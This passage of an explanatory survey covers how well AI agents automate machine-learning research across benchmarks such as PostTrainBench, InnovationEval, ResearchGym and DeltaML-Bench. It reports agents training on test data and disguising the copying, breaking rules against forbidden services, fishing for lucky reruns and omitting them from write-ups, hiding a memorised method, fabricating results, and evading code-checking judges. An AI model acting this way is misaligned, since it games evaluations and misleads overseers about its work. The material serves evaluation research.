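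The evidence that agents are weak on graph tasks is reasonable, because none came near the published score, though that score belongs to an ensemble with about 993 million parameters that would be hard to match in an hour. The evidence on segmentation is less clear, because there is no comparable human result and the best agent greatly improved the starting script. Results varied widely between agents, and two of the seven averaged below the starting script.

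Agents almost matched the published error on ETTh1 in Kampa and colleagues' study, but did badly on the same dataset in Yang and colleagues' study. Although the scores aren't directly comparable, the starting points may explain some of the contrast. Kampa and colleagues' script already contained a simple forecasting model whose error was within 2.4% of the published one, while Yang and colleagues' agents had to choose a model themselves. Even with a model supplied, three of Kampa and colleagues' seven agents made the forecasts slightly worse on average.

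Running more experiments didn't lead to better results. Qwen 3.6 Plus launched the most training scripts and had the lowest overall score, often because it varied the settings of a single design. Claude Opus 4.7 launched among the fewest scripts and had the highest score. It tried several designs and dropped the weak ones early. GPT-5.5 was the only agent that regularly blended different kinds of models, and it typically stopped with about half its time unused.

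Outright failures were rare, and most had little to do with machine learning. In three runs, an agent trained a usable model but saved it in a form that the scoring program couldn't load. An expert would probably catch this by loading the saved file once before finishing.

### A contest won under human direction

In March 2026, Chris Deotte of NVIDIA won a live Kaggle contest to predict which customers would leave a telecoms company, with the help of three language models. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026) is his own account. A live contest avoids two of MLE-bench's problems, because nobody could have published the winning solution beforehand and the other entrants had access to current tools.

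Deotte had GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 follow a workflow that expert Kaggle competitors had already worked out. The language models explored the data, built simple predictive models, created new input features and then combined the best predictive models. They wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry was a stack of 150 predictive models in four levels, in which later models learn from the predictions of earlier ones.

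Stacking can go wrong because a model's predictions on its own training examples are misleadingly accurate. The standard solution is to split the data into, say, five parts and train five copies of the model, each on four parts. Each copy predicts the part it wasn't trained on, and the next-level model is trained on those predictions. Deotte's example prompts ask for files of these predictions, so the expert supplied the method and the AI models wrote the code.

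The win shows what an expert can do with agents, but not whether the agents would have won alone or how Deotte would have placed without them. NVIDIA also sells the GPUs that the account recommends for running experiments quickly.

### Overfitting to the validation score

With 850 experiments, some models will score well on the validation set partly by chance. Unlike seed noise, this problem doesn't show up when the code is rerun, because a model that happens to suit the validation examples will suit them every time. Only new examples can show whether the model is really better.

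Suppose 100 models are each right on 85% of all possible cases, and a worker compares them on 2,000 validation examples. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

If the models made independent mistakes, the best of them would appear to be right about 87% of the time but would average 85% on new data. Real variants of a model share most of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but an agent that submits all night has many more chances to find a variant that scores well by luck.

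Kaggle guards against overfitting by keeping two leaderboards. Contestants see their scores on the public one during the contest, but the private one decides the final ranking. Chan and colleagues use the private leaderboards because they found entries that had overfitted to the public ones. Kampa and colleagues use the validation score as the result in four of their seven tasks, including image and news classification, where the agents looked strongest. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the news result, because the best agent leads the published result by 2.7 points, and the standard deviation of a score on 7,600 test articles is about 0.3 points.

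Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, includes a check for overfitting to the validation set. It has 29 machine-learning tasks, including some that go beyond fixed datasets, such as making a model run faster. Agents work on each task for 24 hours, can submit as often as they like, and see a validation score after each submission. Whenever that score is a new best, the system also scores the submission on a hidden test, without showing the agent the result. If the validation score keeps rising while the hidden score falls, the agent has probably begun to overfit. The published curves for Claude Fable 5.1 on one task include such a fall.

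To combine different metrics, Bespoke Labs converts each score to a reward. A trivial baseline earns 0, and a strong reference solution typically earns 0.5. The main measure is the average hidden-test reward over the whole run, weighted by time:

average reward = (r₁ × t₁ + r₂ × t₂ + …) / T

Here r₁ is the reward held during the first interval, t₁ is that interval's length, and T is the length of the run. An agent with a reward of 0 for the first 2 hours, 0.4 for the next 6 and 0.6 for the last 16 averages 0.5. The same progress therefore raises the average more when it comes earlier.

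Computing the average from validation scores gives V, and from hidden-test scores gives T̂. Bespoke Labs reports the relative gap

(V − T̂) / max(|V|, |T̂|)

With V = 0.6 and T̂ = 0.5, the gap is about 17%. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap alone doesn't prove overfitting. The hidden examples could be harder, for example. A hidden score that drops while the visible score improves is stronger evidence of overfitting.

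Across models, the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the hidden-test result (r = −0.26). The models' ranking depended on the time allowed. GPT-6 Astra had the higher hidden-test reward for about the first three hours, then Fable 5.1 overtook it.

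## Post-training language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large amount of text. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage, but it often fails to answer a question or answers in the wrong form. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools correctly.

Agents can post-train language models without help, but the resulting models are usually much worse than the companies' official ones. In the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, Rank and colleagues report that the best agent averaged 27.9% over seven tests, against 51.1% for the official models. In the March 2026 version, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The detailed results below come from the March version, whose agents are now several model generations old.

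### From base model to assistant

An engineer starts with data, usually requests paired with good answers. She can download public collections, write examples herself or have a model generate them. She then removes errors and anything that overlaps with the test data.

The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

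loss = −(1/T) × sum of log p(each token, given the request and the tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives every token in the answer a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives every token 0.9. To save memory, engineers often use LoRA, which freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices for each large one, and adds their product to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

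A second stage can teach the model which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this stage, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, often 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

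When a program can check answers, the engineer can use reinforcement learning instead. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right and score 1, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. Reinforcement learning therefore works best after fine-tuning has produced a model that sometimes succeeds.

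After each round, the engineer tests the model, reads its mistakes, changes the data or settings and trains again.

### Four base models and seven tests

For each task, Rank and colleagues gave an agent a base model and a test on which to improve the model's score. The four models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each was paired with each of seven tests, for a total of 28 tasks, with a limit of ten hours per task on one H100 GPU. The agents had no starter code or training data, but they could search the web and run the scoring script as often as they liked. The GPU cost at most about $30 per task.

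The overall average gives each test a weight of

1 / (official models' score − base models' score)

before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Closing 10% of the gap between the base and official models therefore adds the same amount to the average on every test. Opus 4.6 closed (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap on average. If the base models' score is unchanged in the ICML version, the best agent there closed about 47%.

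| Test | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | Models trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models | Gap closed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Health advice (HealthBench-Easy) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
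| Short Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |

The 61% on GPQA is less impressive than it looks. Random guessing scores 25% on this multiple-choice test, and the base models score lower because they often fail to answer in the required format. A model that had learned only to pick random answers in that format would have closed nearly as much of the gap as Opus 4.6's models did.

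The leading agents are too close to rank with confidence. Over three runs each, Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.6% and GPT-5.2 21.4%, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.4 points.

All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents mostly wrote new versions of the same training script with different data or settings. Many also stopped early, and Sonnet 4.5 typically finished within two or three hours. More time might not have helped, since Opus 4.5's average score levelled off after about five hours.

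Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and use the right format. They think approaching 50% will probably take reinforcement learning, imitation of stronger models or a new method.

### The few-shot baseline

The second column of numbers in the table shows the base models' scores with few-shot prompting, a baseline that needs no training. The user puts a few solved examples in the prompt so that the model can copy their form. The average score is 18.1%.

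The models Opus 4.6 trained score 5.1 points above that baseline on average. Function calling has a weight of 0.0746 in the average, so their 74.2-point gain on it adds 5.5 points, which is more than the whole lead. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of the agent's work produced slightly lower scores than a longer prompt did.

The trained models did face a harder test, because only GSM8K supplied solved examples. Training can be worthwhile for an owner who wants correct answers without a long prompt. But much of what the agents did was bring out abilities the base models already had. With examples in the prompt, the base Qwen3-4B writes 67.7% of the HumanEval functions correctly. Few-shot prompting is therefore worth trying before paying an agent to post-train a model.

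### Why function calling went so well

In the function-calling test, the model must return a valid call with exactly the right values. The base models fail almost every time, even when given examples, but the task requires little reasoning. Public datasets contain many examples of such calls, and an agent can tell immediately from the score whether its latest training run helped.

AIME is just as narrow and its answers are just as easy to check, but Opus 4.6 closed only 12% of the gap there. Success therefore also requires that the model be able to learn the missing skill from a few hours of training. Imitating examples can teach a format quickly, but solving competition problems takes many steps of correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning has few correct answers to learn from at first, because a model that solves a problem 1.7% of the time has only about a 13% chance of solving it at least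 once in eight attempts.

Rank and colleagues highlight three cases in which a model post-trained by an agent outscored the developer's official version. The largest margin was on function calling, where the agent's Gemma-3-4B scored 89% and Google's scored 67%. The agent's SmolLM3-3B scored 91% on function calling, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. This is better evidence of skill, because Hugging Face had specifically trained its version to use tools. In the third case, the agent's Gemma-3-4B scored 33% on GPQA and Google's scored 31%. GPQA has 448 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, and a two-point lead picked from many runs could easily be luck.

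These are also the highest scores, not typical ones. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that reached 89%, averaged only 30.8% on function calling across all four base models. Its results also varied greatly between runs, so a single run would not reliably beat the official model.

### Specialists against general-purpose models

The comparison with the official models favours each side in a different way. Their makers typically used at least a hundred times as many GPU hours as an agent had. But each official model used the same weights for all seven tests, while an agent could train a separate model for each test and ignore any other abilities that model might lose.

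The averages therefore compare 28 specialized models with four general-purpose ones. The specialized models scored much lower overall even though their task was easier, probably because the agents had a small budget and used simple methods.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the overall score measures broad post-training competence. The score covers a broad range of tasks, but no agent had to produce a broadly capable model. Rank and colleagues also tested each model only on its target, so their results do not show how much its other abilities declined.

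### Training on the test and other shortcuts

The agents were not allowed to train on test data, change the scoring script or start from any model except the assigned one. A separate agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex checked each run's code for forbidden data or models. Flagged runs received the base model's score.

In a later group of agents, the judge flagged five for training on test material, in 23 cases total. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had 12 of these cases in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the entire GPQA test and repeated it ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a script of supposedly new examples and, in one case, changed the function names to hide the copying.

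Some violations were harder to classify. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring criteria for health advice and wrote training data to match. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, which a careful engineer could also do by accident. The function-calling test can lead to a similar mistake because its public copy labels the test questions as training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on those questions, which is a reason to treat its 89% with some caution even though that result stood.

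Agents also broke rules after long periods of failure. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate data. About four and a half hours later, with its models still producing garbled text, it used the service anyway. The instruction had probably dropped out of its working memory. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B.

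Earlier agents had altered the scoring software, so Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added the judge. They acknowledge that the judge can miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules. A test written after the agent finishes would be a stronger check, because the agent could not have trained on it.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tests agents on a more tightly controlled post-training task. It covers ten alignment failures, which are behaviours that conflict with what a model's developers intend. They include lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false belief, obeying disguised harmful requests and revealing private information.

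For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one H200, received its scores and tried again. The agents shared their results and code. They knew the names of the three to five benchmarks used for scoring but never saw the test questions, and they could not use a stronger model to generate training data.

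On each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to perfection that the method covers:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the result is 43%, while their ordinary average would be 50%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its original score gets zero.

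The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model in all ten cases on another benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents had fewer ways to cheat than in *PostTrainBench*. A monitor read their code before each run, and the hidden test was stored under a user account they could not access. A later review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the reviewer was also Opus 4.8 and may have missed other cases.

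### Against 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each. Each person had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could use AI to search for papers and write up their proposals, but the ideas had to be their own. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten failures.

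The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On average, the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers could not test anything. They submitted written proposals, and the study's team implemented each one and trained the model with three seeds. A proposal that failed on even one benchmark scored zero, and its author had no chance to find out why and fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

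The agents received about 150 scores for each failure. As with training recipes, the best of 150 noisy results will look better than it is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas.

The agents also had more working time, up to 240 agent-hours against eight hours for a researcher. Their budget was not much larger, and it was probably a smaller advantage than the feedback. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees over 48 hours, plus the cost of around 75 GPU hours for training.

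The time it took the agents to beat the researchers supports this. If the agents tested methods at a steady pace over the 48 hours, they had tested about 20 by the time they beat the best of roughly four untested human proposals. The study therefore gives little reason to think that an agent's first idea is better than a specialist's. It does show that agents can use quick tests to find a better method for very little money. A fairer contest would let the researchers train models and see scores too.

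Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, an average of their best results over several runs, and that six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But it puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The central idea of both that proposal and the agents' best method is to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question.

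Chen and colleagues then tested whether human ideas make good starting points. In 30 runs, the agents began with one of the human proposals, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups finished with similar scores. However, all the agents had read the same survey of published research, and those given a human proposal could abandon it after a fair try.

### Narrow and broad training targets

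When an agent trains a model for one benchmark, the gains may not carry over to others. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, a commentary on the August study, describes an experiment from its appendix in which agents worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. The agents had no access to the test questions, so the method had adapted to the style of one benchmark without memorizing its answers.

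Using several different benchmarks largely solved this problem, as the hidden tests show, but the models still lost some other abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly reduced a model's scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Because their samples were small, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A company would probably not release a general assistant with losses that large, even if its safety scores had improved.

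In a broader test from the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, by changing only the training data. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and another judges the responses. Chen and colleagues rejected any dataset that made one of the failures significantly worse or made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

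In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets. The best one contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8 closes 72%. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment training. That figure warrants caution because the early version had already received some training on alignment data, Sonnet 5 optimised directly for the score used to judge the result, and production training has to meet many requirements that the audit doesn't measure. The result is still more impressive than the function-calling record because Sonnet 5 had to improve ten behaviours together and nearly matched the released model on them.

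## Finding or rebuilding a method when the score is given

Claude Sonnet 5 reduced ten alignment failures at once by changing the training data, a familiar way to raise the score it was given. In other tasks, the agent has a score but no ready method, and may have to invent a training technique it has never seen or rebuild one from a written description. Agents have so far done much worse at these tasks than at tuning, which suggests that a clear score is not enough.

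Researchers usually build these tasks from published papers. They keep a paper's data, its scoring program and the older methods it improved on, but remove the new method. The agent then tries to beat the older methods, and the paper's result serves as the human reference.

The studies report results in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the old method scores 80, the human method 84 and the agent's method 81. The agent achieved 25% of the human method's gain over the old method and 96% of the human method's score, and it improved on the old method by 1.25%.

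### The human method, SDPO

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, published in October 2026, tests agents against a single human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues designed SDPO (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026) to fix a weakness of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives each answer a single score. If one wrong token makes a 300-token program fail, GRPO makes all 300 tokens less likely.

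SDPO has the model look at its own answer again, with more information, to find the tokens at fault:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. A program checks them and returns feedback, such as an error message. If one of the answers is correct, it can serve as feedback for the failed ones.
3. The same model receives the question together with the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer. The training program calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of its original answer.
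4. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities, so that next time it is less likely to make the mistake even without the feedback.

At each point in the answer, the correction for a possible next token is

log [p(token, given the question, the feedback and the tokens before it) / p(token, given the question and the tokens before it)]

A token gets a correction of −2.3 if its probability drops from 0.6 to 0.06 after the feedback, and zero if its probability stays the same. This adds little computation, because calculating probabilities for existing text is much faster than generating new text.

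SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO. On competitive programming problems, where the feedback included error messages, it scored 48.8%, compared with 41.2%.

The 70.2% average combines results that vary widely. Hübotter and colleagues trained two models on five subjects each, giving ten comparisons after five hours of training. SDPO beat GRPO in seven and trailed it in three. Chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of SDPO's total lead, mostly because one model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. A different choice of subjects could have made SDPO look much better or hardly useful.

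### 3,000 GPU-hours for each agent

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new post-training technique that would score higher than a strong existing baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. Each agent had to think of ideas, write the code, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

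That is a reasonable budget for this kind of work. One of the SDPO paper's training runs took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. If InnovationEval's runs were about as large, each agent could do around 125 of them, or 12 complete tests covering both models and all five subjects. That is enough to try several ideas properly, but not to search through hundreds as agents do when tuning small models.

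On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. However, its method slowed training considerably, and the task did not allow part of it. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the allowed part, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to, much as agents in prediction contests mostly recombine known parts. Fable 5's technique produced no gain.

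### Reruns reported as progress

Both agents claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. Both models recognized in their transcripts that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

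Picking the best of many runs can easily produce a gain of this size by luck. Suppose scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten runs of a useless method would then look about 1.5 points better than a typical run. SDPO's average lead on science and tool use was 3.6 points, so a useless method would appear to achieve more than 40% of that lead by luck alone.

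The SDPO paper also reports each method's highest accuracy within the time limit, which favours lucky checkpoints. Because it does this for both SDPO and GRPO, the inflation should largely cancel out, unlike when an agent repeats only its own method.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that contributed little to the score, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models had drawn on in their reasoning. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, someone had to check every claim before the results could be trusted, and the agent's cost should include that labour.

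### Agents that already knew the method

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Owen and Bye ran them on the task anyway, to see how an agent would do if it didn't have to find the idea.

Astra got the highest score of any model tested, by building on a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, got several poor results and gave up. It then presented another change as its main contribution, but that change added little to its score. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

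Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. The details of SDPO make the difficulty of carrying them out plausible. Hübotter and colleagues say that an engineer can add SDPO to existing training software with minor changes, so the amount of code is probably not the main difficulty. But they found that training was much more stable with two refinements, and they also searched for good hyperparameters. One refinement prevents the model that judges the answers from changing too quickly, and the other measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities in a more balanced way. An agent that leaves out a refinement or picks a poor learning rate could see SDPO fail and wrongly conclude that the idea is bad. Fable 5.1 changed its plan after several failed experiments, which would fit this explanation, though Owen and Bye do not identify the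 cause.

The runs with Astra and Fable 5.1 are weaker evidence about execution than the run in which Fable 5 had the paper, because a model may remember only part of a method. Also, if the instructions still required something new, a model that recognized SDPO had a reason not to copy it completely.

Agents have had trouble rebuilding methods before. In PaperBench, a 2025 replication test that required agents to write the code themselves, an agent scored about 27% and human researchers 41% on a subset of papers that both attempted. That result is now dated, and it is more useful to know that a much newer model still fell short of SDPO when given the paper.

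OpenAI estimates from measurements of its own research work that agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching them. Rebuilding a training method requires both. Agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October.

Knowing the design helped far more with GPU kernels, where written advice raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 59% to 99% of the experts' speed. Measuring a kernel's speed takes seconds, so an agent that implements the advice badly finds out quickly and can try again. With SDPO, a bad result after hours of training could come from a bug, a poor setting, bad luck or a bad idea.

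### ResearchGym and its one success

InnovationEval has one target method. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, used five, all from papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. The papers cover different problems:

- dividing materials-science text into tokens
- matching images with text
- explaining predictions about time series
- learning new categories without forgetting old ones
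- reinforcement learning from stored experience

The researchers started with 1,387 papers. A language model and a set of filters reduced these to 90 that had public code and data and could run on a modest GPU. The researchers then chose five by hand, removed each paper's new method from its code, and confirmed that putting it back reproduced the published scores with only small differences. Without this check, an agent could be unfairly faulted for missing a score that its test set-up cannot produce.

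Each of the five tasks has several parts, usually different datasets, for a total of 39. An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 to 24 hours on one GPU and $10 to $20 to spend. It beat the supplied baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. On average it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the parts, and its scores stopped improving after about nine hours.

The one successful run, on the time-series task, also beat the human method. That method came from a paper that had earned a "spotlight" at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. But any single run of GPT-5 would most likely have failed. Garikaparthi and colleagues found a similar gap between best and typical results in two later commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2.

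One success in 15 runs gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 32% for the true success rate. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs covered only five tasks.

The failures had a lot to do with how the agent managed its work. It stuck with weak ideas, gave up on experiments too soon, used its time badly and had trouble running several experiments in parallel. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) found impatience and poor use of resources in agents running on GPT-5, Claude 4 and two other models. Those agents showed promise on work that was mainly coding but struggled when they had to change an algorithm that broke easily.

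In the earlier *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which uses seven machine-learning research competitions, the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entrant. Sol's 15% on InnovationEval is only slightly higher, but the two tests use different tasks and very different human references, so comparing them gives some idea of the direction of progress but little idea of how much agents have improved.

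### Starting from the published method

An easier version of the problem gives the agent the human method's code and asks for any improvement. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) has 48 such tasks, made from papers published after January 2024. The agent gets the paper, its code, the dataset and the published score, and works on one H100. The code comes from real research projects and is often awkward to run, but the researchers dropped a project if a person couldn't start its training program within 15 to 20 minutes.

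Moukpe and colleagues tested two 2025 models in two harnesses. Modular is a standard loop based on METR's. Their own harness, ARG, explores a tree of solutions, backtracks when a branch fails, and analyses its failures before trying again. They ran each combination four times per task with a six-hour limit and twice with a twelve-hour limit. They counted any improvement on the published score as a success.

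| Model and harness | Success, 6-hour limit | Success, 12-hour limit | Runs flagged for cheating, 6-hour limit | Runs flagged for cheating, 12-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 22.9% | 33.3% | 47.9% |

GPT-5's success rate more than tripled with the ARG harness at both time limits, while Sonnet 4's changed much less. Some flagged runs contained invented results, such as a fixed score returned by code that didn't train anything. None of the ARG runs were flagged, but Moukpe and colleagues did not test which of ARG's features was responsible or measure how often their checks miss cheating or raise false alarms.

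The 49% success rate was measured against a much lower bar than the one-in-15 rate. If a published score comes from a typical run and the code reproduces it, rerunning the same code has about an even chance of beating it by a tiny amount. Nobody checked that the 48 projects reproduce their published scores, so some baselines may be easier to beat than they look and others may be out of reach.

The size of the improvements is more informative. GPT-5 with ARG improved scores by about 10% on average at either time limit, which is too much to be luck. But across the eight combinations of model, harness and time limit, the five most improved tasks account for 58% to 98% of the total improvement, and in six of the eight the median task shows no improvement.

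Some of the large gains probably came from weak baselines. GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in all six runs on a dataset of California house prices. The score to beat came from a paper about generating artificial tables, so little effort may have gone into predicting prices accurately. No combination of model and harness improved on any of the three tasks that use the CIFAR image sets, which researchers have worked on for many years. Success was more common on tasks with tables of data (58% for GPT-5 with ARG at six hours) than on those with graphs and molecules (18%).

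Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if every run had been equally likely to succeed. With a 33.9% chance for each six-hour run, four runs would have produced at least one success on 81% of the tasks. The actual figure was 62.5%, because the agent tended to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. Extra time may not explain the higher success rate with the twelve-hour limit, since GPT-5 with ARG used only 3.4 hours per run on average, an hour more than with the six-hour limit.

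### How much a failure to match a paper means

InnovationEval's results depend on one method, SDPO, which may be unusually hard or easy for an agent to find. SDPO's gains are so uneven that 15% of them could mean a modest improvement on every subject or a good result on one. Owen and Bye call the results early and plan to add more tasks, and until they do, the 15% is best read as Sol's result on one problem.

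The small number of runs is a more serious weakness. GPT-5 beat a human method in one of 15 runs on ResearchGym. If Sol and Fable 5 each made one attempt with the same chance of matching SDPO, both would fail 87% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success would require 44 runs. InnovationEval is therefore good evidence that these agents can't reliably find such a method, but weak evidence that they never could.

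Each new model may have been trained on the paper, as Astra and Fable 5.1 were, so rerunning the same test on newer models doesn't solve the problem. Researchers have to keep finding recent papers, and every change of paper makes it harder to compare one generation of models with the next.

The human reference is also a published success, whereas many research projects produce no useful method and are seldom published. Suppose that one project in 20, given this starting point and budget, would find a gain as large as SDPO's. An agent as good as the average research team would then fail 19 times out of 20, and two such agents would both fail 90% of the time. ResearchGym's reference is even more selective, because it uses papers that conferences singled out from those they had accepted. An agent that fails to match these papers may therefore still be as good as a typical researcher with the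 same budget. To test that, several human teams would have to start from the same code, with the same number of GPU-hours and no knowledge of the paper.

Selection does not explain why Fable 5 fell short when it had the paper. Hübotter and colleagues had already shown that the idea worked, so the agent faced no risk of pursuing a dead end. But it still had to get the details right and recognize a promising method after a bad first result. An engineer using an agent to implement a new training method should therefore expect to check the settings and rerun the comparison, even when the paper is freely available.

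## Research questions without a fixed score, and work with slow results

An agent trying to match SDPO has a clear score to raise. Many research questions and some everyday engineering tasks have no score. Other work has a clear score that takes days or weeks to obtain. Researchers often mention these two difficulties together, as Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) do in *RE-Bench* when they refer to clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops, but an engineer can face either one without the other.

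### Unclear goals and slow results

Suppose a company asks an engineer to make its automatic summaries of customer calls more useful. She can change the instructions and read new summaries within a minute. But nobody has decided whether a useful summary is a short one, a complete one or one that tells staff what to do next, so she can't tell which version is best.

Now suppose she has to choose the mix of text for training a large language model, and the score is the model's loss on held-out text after three weeks of training. The goal is exact, but with one cluster she can finish only 17 trials a year. Karpathy's autoresearch loop runs five-minute trials, so it can finish 17 in under an hour and a half.

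More GPUs would help with the second task, as would shorter runs on a smaller model if its results predict the large model's. Neither would help with the summaries until someone decides what "useful" means. InnovationEval is closer to the training example, because Epoch AI gave its agents a score that took hours of training to obtain.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions with no fixed score. They call their method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as a human team without seeing the team's paper. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training.

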